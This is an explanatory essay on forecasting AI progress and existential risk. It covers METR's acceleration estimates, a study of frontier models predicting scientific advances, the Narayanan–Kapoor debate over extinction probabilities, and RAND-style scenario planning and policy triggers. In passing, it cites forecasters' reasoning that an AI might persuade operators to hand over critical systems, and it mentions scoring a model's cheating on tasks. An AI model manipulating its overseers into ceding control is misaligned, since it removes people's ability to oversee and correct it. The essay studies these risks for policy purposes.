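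The rows of the table above differ in this respect, and researchers can't tell from a single doubling which row is right. They would need to measure the pace over several more generations.

Few forecasters expected the speed-up to come this soon. As with reasoning models, people had a better idea of how progress might speed up than of when. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace in 2026. In the pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters considered a threefold acceleration by 2029 possible but unlikely. METR reports that both groups thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate rapidly, and that both doubted growth in physical compute would.

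### AI as a forecaster of science

AI models might eventually predict breakthroughs better than people do. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The main results cover advances made after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The models had to predict whether and when an advance would happen, choose the method that would achieve it and propose a method of their own.

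The six models were much better at choosing methods than at predicting events. GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, it was right 49% of the time, and none of the models did much better than chance. All six gave dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and almost three years for the older GPT-4o. In one case, GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that appeared in December 2025.

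The yes-or-no questions may not be a fair test of foresight. The team made up advances that didn't happen by altering details of real findings, so a model had to distinguish a true result from a similar false one. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% even on findings from before its knowledge cutoff, whose answers it could have seen. This suggests the questions were hard for reasons other than having to predict the future.

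The late dates are also partly a result of how the team chose the events, because the test includes only advances that had arrived by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks that an advance has an even chance of arriving by 2028. If it arrives by March 2026, the answer "2028" counts as too late. If it arrives in 2031, the test leaves it out and never records that the answer was too early. A model that always names a near date will do well on such a test, which may be why Llama 3.3, the worst of the six at choosing methods, had the best score for dates.

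Extra information from before the cutoff improved the forecasts, but large errors remained. To learn whether AI is worse at forecasting than people, researchers would have to ask scientists the same questions before the results are known.

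## Whether uncertain forecasts should guide decisions

Governments and companies must make decisions about AI before anyone knows which forecasts are right. Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to use, because they have the least evidence and could justify the most drastic laws. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no existing estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is good enough to guide governments.

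### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it owes an explanation to the people who lose access to them. A probability alone isn't an explanation, so the forecaster must be able to justify it from past frequencies, a theory or personal judgement.

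Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

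Theory can support a forecast when there are no past cases to count, as it does for large asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI risk, which depends on inventions and on how people govern them. Compute-based models rely on assumptions about the brain that are less certain than those behind the asteroid estimates, and they don't address loss of control.

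The remaining basis for forecasts is personal judgement. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts gave between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and the middle half gave between almost zero and 1%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Their written reasons included the ideas that AI might persuade operators to hand over critical systems and that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no reason to trust a forecaster's hunch over anyone else's.

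Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record may not make up for a missing explanation when the risk is rare, because exaggerating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a trillion forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to have the better Brier score. Stating *q* when the true probability is *p* worsens the expected score by only (*q* − *p*)². This averages about 0.00003 on the 1% of questions where the second forecaster exaggerates, and 0.0000003 over all questions, so luck easily hides the difference between the two forecasters.

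The trillion figure depends heavily on this set-up. If both people answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough. Asking only about unlikely events would work even better. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events should see about three of them happen, and if the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none does. Researchers could use this to identify people who routinely give a 1% chance to much less likely events, though the same check on forecasts of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events. But accuracy about rare storms or bankruptcies may not carry over to AI, however many questions researchers ask.

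### Why the estimates vary so much

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, argues that people disagree widely about the chance of human extinction partly because it has no natural limits to narrow their guesses. By contrast, people who don't know the population of Tanzania can still rule out ten thousand and twenty billion.

Good data don't necessarily make a forecast reliable. Researchers fitted a curve to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, showing how the chance of an attack falls as its death toll rises. titotal extended the curve to the whole human population, got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism within 50 years, and advised readers not to take the figure seriously. The recorded death tolls span about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation adds seven more. The curve's slope had also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the years,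 and a difference of 1 in the slope changes the result ten-million-fold over seven powers of ten.

Modesty can also mislead. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked about a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of several steps can turn small disagreements into large ones. If a disaster requires six steps, someone who gives each an 80% chance gets 26% overall, while someone who gives each 40% gets 0.4%, so a twofold disagreement about each step becomes a 64-fold disagreement about the result. Multiplying also leads to errors when forecasters treat related steps as independent. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination,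 partly by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the contest. But a candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than expected and so more likely to survive the next.

Agreement isn't always reassuring either, because forecasters can influence each other. If a prominent researcher guesses 5% for some new danger, others may start from that figure, and it can come to seem moderate without any new evidence. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a scholarly review of existential risk estimates, is less dismissive. It finds no single best method but recommends wider use of structured expert surveys such as Delphi studies, and it criticises researchers for citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

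### The replies

People who refuse to state a probability still have to guess. Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that vague words only hide the guess. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but readers can't tell whether "negligible" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

Hickman, who worked for Metaculus when she wrote this, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the preceding weeks, one magazine wrote that Russia probably wouldn't invade, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and a news site declared that it would not happen. Over the same period, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Readers could use the numbers to see how opinion was changing and, afterwards, who had been right.

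Nobody will be able to score a forecast of human extinction in this way. Hickman suggests judging forecasters by their predictions of nearer events in AI instead. This is reasonable for forecasts of AI progress, but in the persuasion tournament, accuracy on short-range questions didn't show whose long-term forecasts of risk to trust.

Numerical forecasts can be checked against each other as well as against events. Hickman describes a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000 if that happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction afterwards is already 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman uses the example to show how people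 update their beliefs and doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said that the risk was "very low and would rise somewhat".

Another objection is that unreliable probabilities give nobody grounds for confidence that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their blog, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this when everyone else's estimates were so uncertain. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

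In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so they explicitly leave out the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. This principle concerns when governments may use force. People can accept it without believing that the risk is low, and it doesn't make inaction safe. Another commenter at AI Snake Oil recalled a thought experiment in which humanity receives reliable but vague news that aliens will arrive in 20 years. There would be no past cases and little theory to base a forecast on, but few people would conclude that governments should do nothing.

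Both sides concede several points. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and that forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them. They also want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates. Hickman accepts that intervening in AI has costs, that much of the disagreement comes from different worldviews, and that the exact figures matter less than identifying the warning signs of a disaster. They still disagree about whether an estimate such as 5% can justify restricting AI development.

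### A decision with a range of probabilities

Suppose a rule costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50. It pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. If credible estimates run from 0.5% to 20%, they differ by more than an order of magnitude and don't settle whether to adopt the rule. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as saying that the well-known estimates of existential risks in his book *The Precipice* are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

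Suppose a preparatory step, such as training inspectors, costs 0.1 and would halve the loss from the disaster, saving 25. It is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.1 ÷ 25, or 0.4%. For each option, the table shows the cost plus the remaining loss multiplied by the chance of that loss.

| Chance of the loss | Do nothing | Preparatory step | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.125 | 1 |
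| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.225 | 1 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3.6% | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 10 | 5.1 | 1 |

The step is better than doing nothing at every risk estimate from 0.5% to 20%, so people who disagree about the risk can still agree to take the step. Having the step as an option also raises the estimate needed to justify the rule, which is better than both the step and doing nothing only above 3.6%.

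But the step isn't always enough. If the true chance is 20%, the loss from relying on the step is 4.1 greater than the loss from adopting the rule. If the chance is 0.5%, the loss from adopting the rule is only about 0.8 greater. A planner who wants to minimize the worst possible mistake would therefore choose the full rule, although a cautious official might consider the step safer.

The result also depends on where the range ends. The median superforecaster's 0.38% is just below the 0.4% threshold, and a quarter of superforecasters gave a probability of almost zero. The step would need some other benefit to be worthwhile at these probabilities, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that are worthwhile even if the catastrophe never happens. Having inspectors who can find security flaws in AI systems might meet this condition.

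The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Someone who counts every person who might ever be born could put the loss from extinction at trillions of units instead of 50, and then even a tiny probability would justify almost any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues more moderately that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology humanity might not survive is enough to call for research and precautions. The comparison with Pascal fits this argument less well because 1% isn't a tiny chance. However, the argument works only for someone who accepts a probability of 1% rather than one in a million.

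### Scenarios, triggers and conditional forecasts

Defence planners prepare for possible attacks without first agreeing on how probable they are. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts in the same way, as descriptions of futures that are plausible, serious and hard to handle. An agency might write one scenario in which AGI arrives in 2029 and another in which progress stalls until 2050, then list what it would wish it had done in each. Actions that appear on both lists are good candidates for robust planning, which means choosing policies that work reasonably well in many futures rather than the best policy for one.

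For governments, Sarma and colleagues include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination in this group. Other RAND work applies the same idea to strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep its long-term options open. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* describes the emergence of AGI between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, as plausible and proposes an official AGI Preparedness Report for Europe.

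Some policies make sense only if AI develops on a particular timeline. For these, Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers, which are observable events that make a government reconsider its plans. Their examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The right trigger depends on the policy. Security measures should take effect when a developer's tests reveal a dangerous ability, before the product is on sale. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are measurable, although governments need years to build the necessary retraining and insurance schemes.

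An official can use a conditional forecast to judge whether a rule would help, which a single 20% estimate of the chance of disaster doesn't show. If forecasters put the chance at 20% without the rule and 5% with it, the rule reduces the expected loss in the earlier example by 7.5, far more than its cost of 1.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread, because governments are more likely to adopt rules when they are already worried. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% chance of disaster, or calm, with a 2% chance, and a rule would halve the risk in either case. If governments adopt the rule in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of calm ones, the chance of disaster is 8.2% with the rule and 5.6% without it, so the rule appears to increase the risk even though it halves it. Forecasters can avoid this problem by imagining that a coin toss decides whether the government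 adopts the rule.

A "no policy" baseline is also hard to define for AI. A commenter at AI Snake Oil pointed out that climate scientists can compare a policy with business as usual, because companies have little reason to cut emissions unless forced to. AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions. A forecast "without safety measures" would therefore describe a world that nobody expects, so forecasters need to specify which measures they mean.

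### RAND's ranking of signals

Someone who has to choose triggers also needs to know which evidence to trust. Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds.

| Signal | Rating | A weakness they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | Compute alone doesn't produce capability |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants are a biased sample |
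| Continued scaling laws | Medium | New methods or measures could break the pattern |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Nobody knows how quickly AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts when AGI will arrive. Steady growth in compute can therefore get a high rating even if it is of little use in predicting whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050.

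Some of the high ratings look generous. The studies cited for compute date from 2022 and 2024, and Costa's audit showed that AI companies have published less about it since then. Investment depends partly on the forecasts, because investors read them.

The movement of forecast dates is calculated entirely from the specific dates that are rated low in the same table. This can be legitimate if the bias in those dates stays constant, but it didn't in the researcher surveys between 2016 and 2022. Individual forecasters also reverse direction. Sarma and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. They reply that the long-run shift remains, because 2030 is still far earlier than the dates of 2050 or later that were common five years before.

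The low rating for specific dates relies partly on Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding about expert and non-expert predictions. The rating is still reasonable, because no forecast of AGI whose date has passed has been correct.

### Unclear and late triggers

Triggers depend on the same measurements that make forecasts unreliable. One proposed trigger is AI completing software projects of several weeks. If that means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol passes under only one of METR's three ways of scoring its cheating, and even then at a 50% success rate. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has a similar problem because it falls within the margin of error of METR's estimate.

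Partly for this reason, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They want triggers to start a review instead. A review protects governments from acting on a faulty benchmark, but it also lets officials explain away one warning after another.

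A trigger may also come too late. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0.5% or 20%. A government can adopt the rule now at a cost of 1, or take the preparatory step and wait for evidence. If the evidence always arrives in time, waiting costs about 0.66 on average, because the government pays for the rule only when it is needed. But if the danger is high and the evidence comes too late, the expected cost is 5.1. Waiting is better only if the chance of late evidence is below about 17%.

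That condition is hard to meet if AI progress is fast. Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest timelines many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready in time, and they conclude that governments should start at once with the ones they can finish quickly.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for this kind of preparation, calling on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. IFP, an American think tank that assessed their case, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated research and on ways to verify what other countries are doing. Someone who doubts the employees' forecast could still support building the ability to slow down if it is cheap enough, but that ability would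 not prevent anything unless governments agreed in time to use it.
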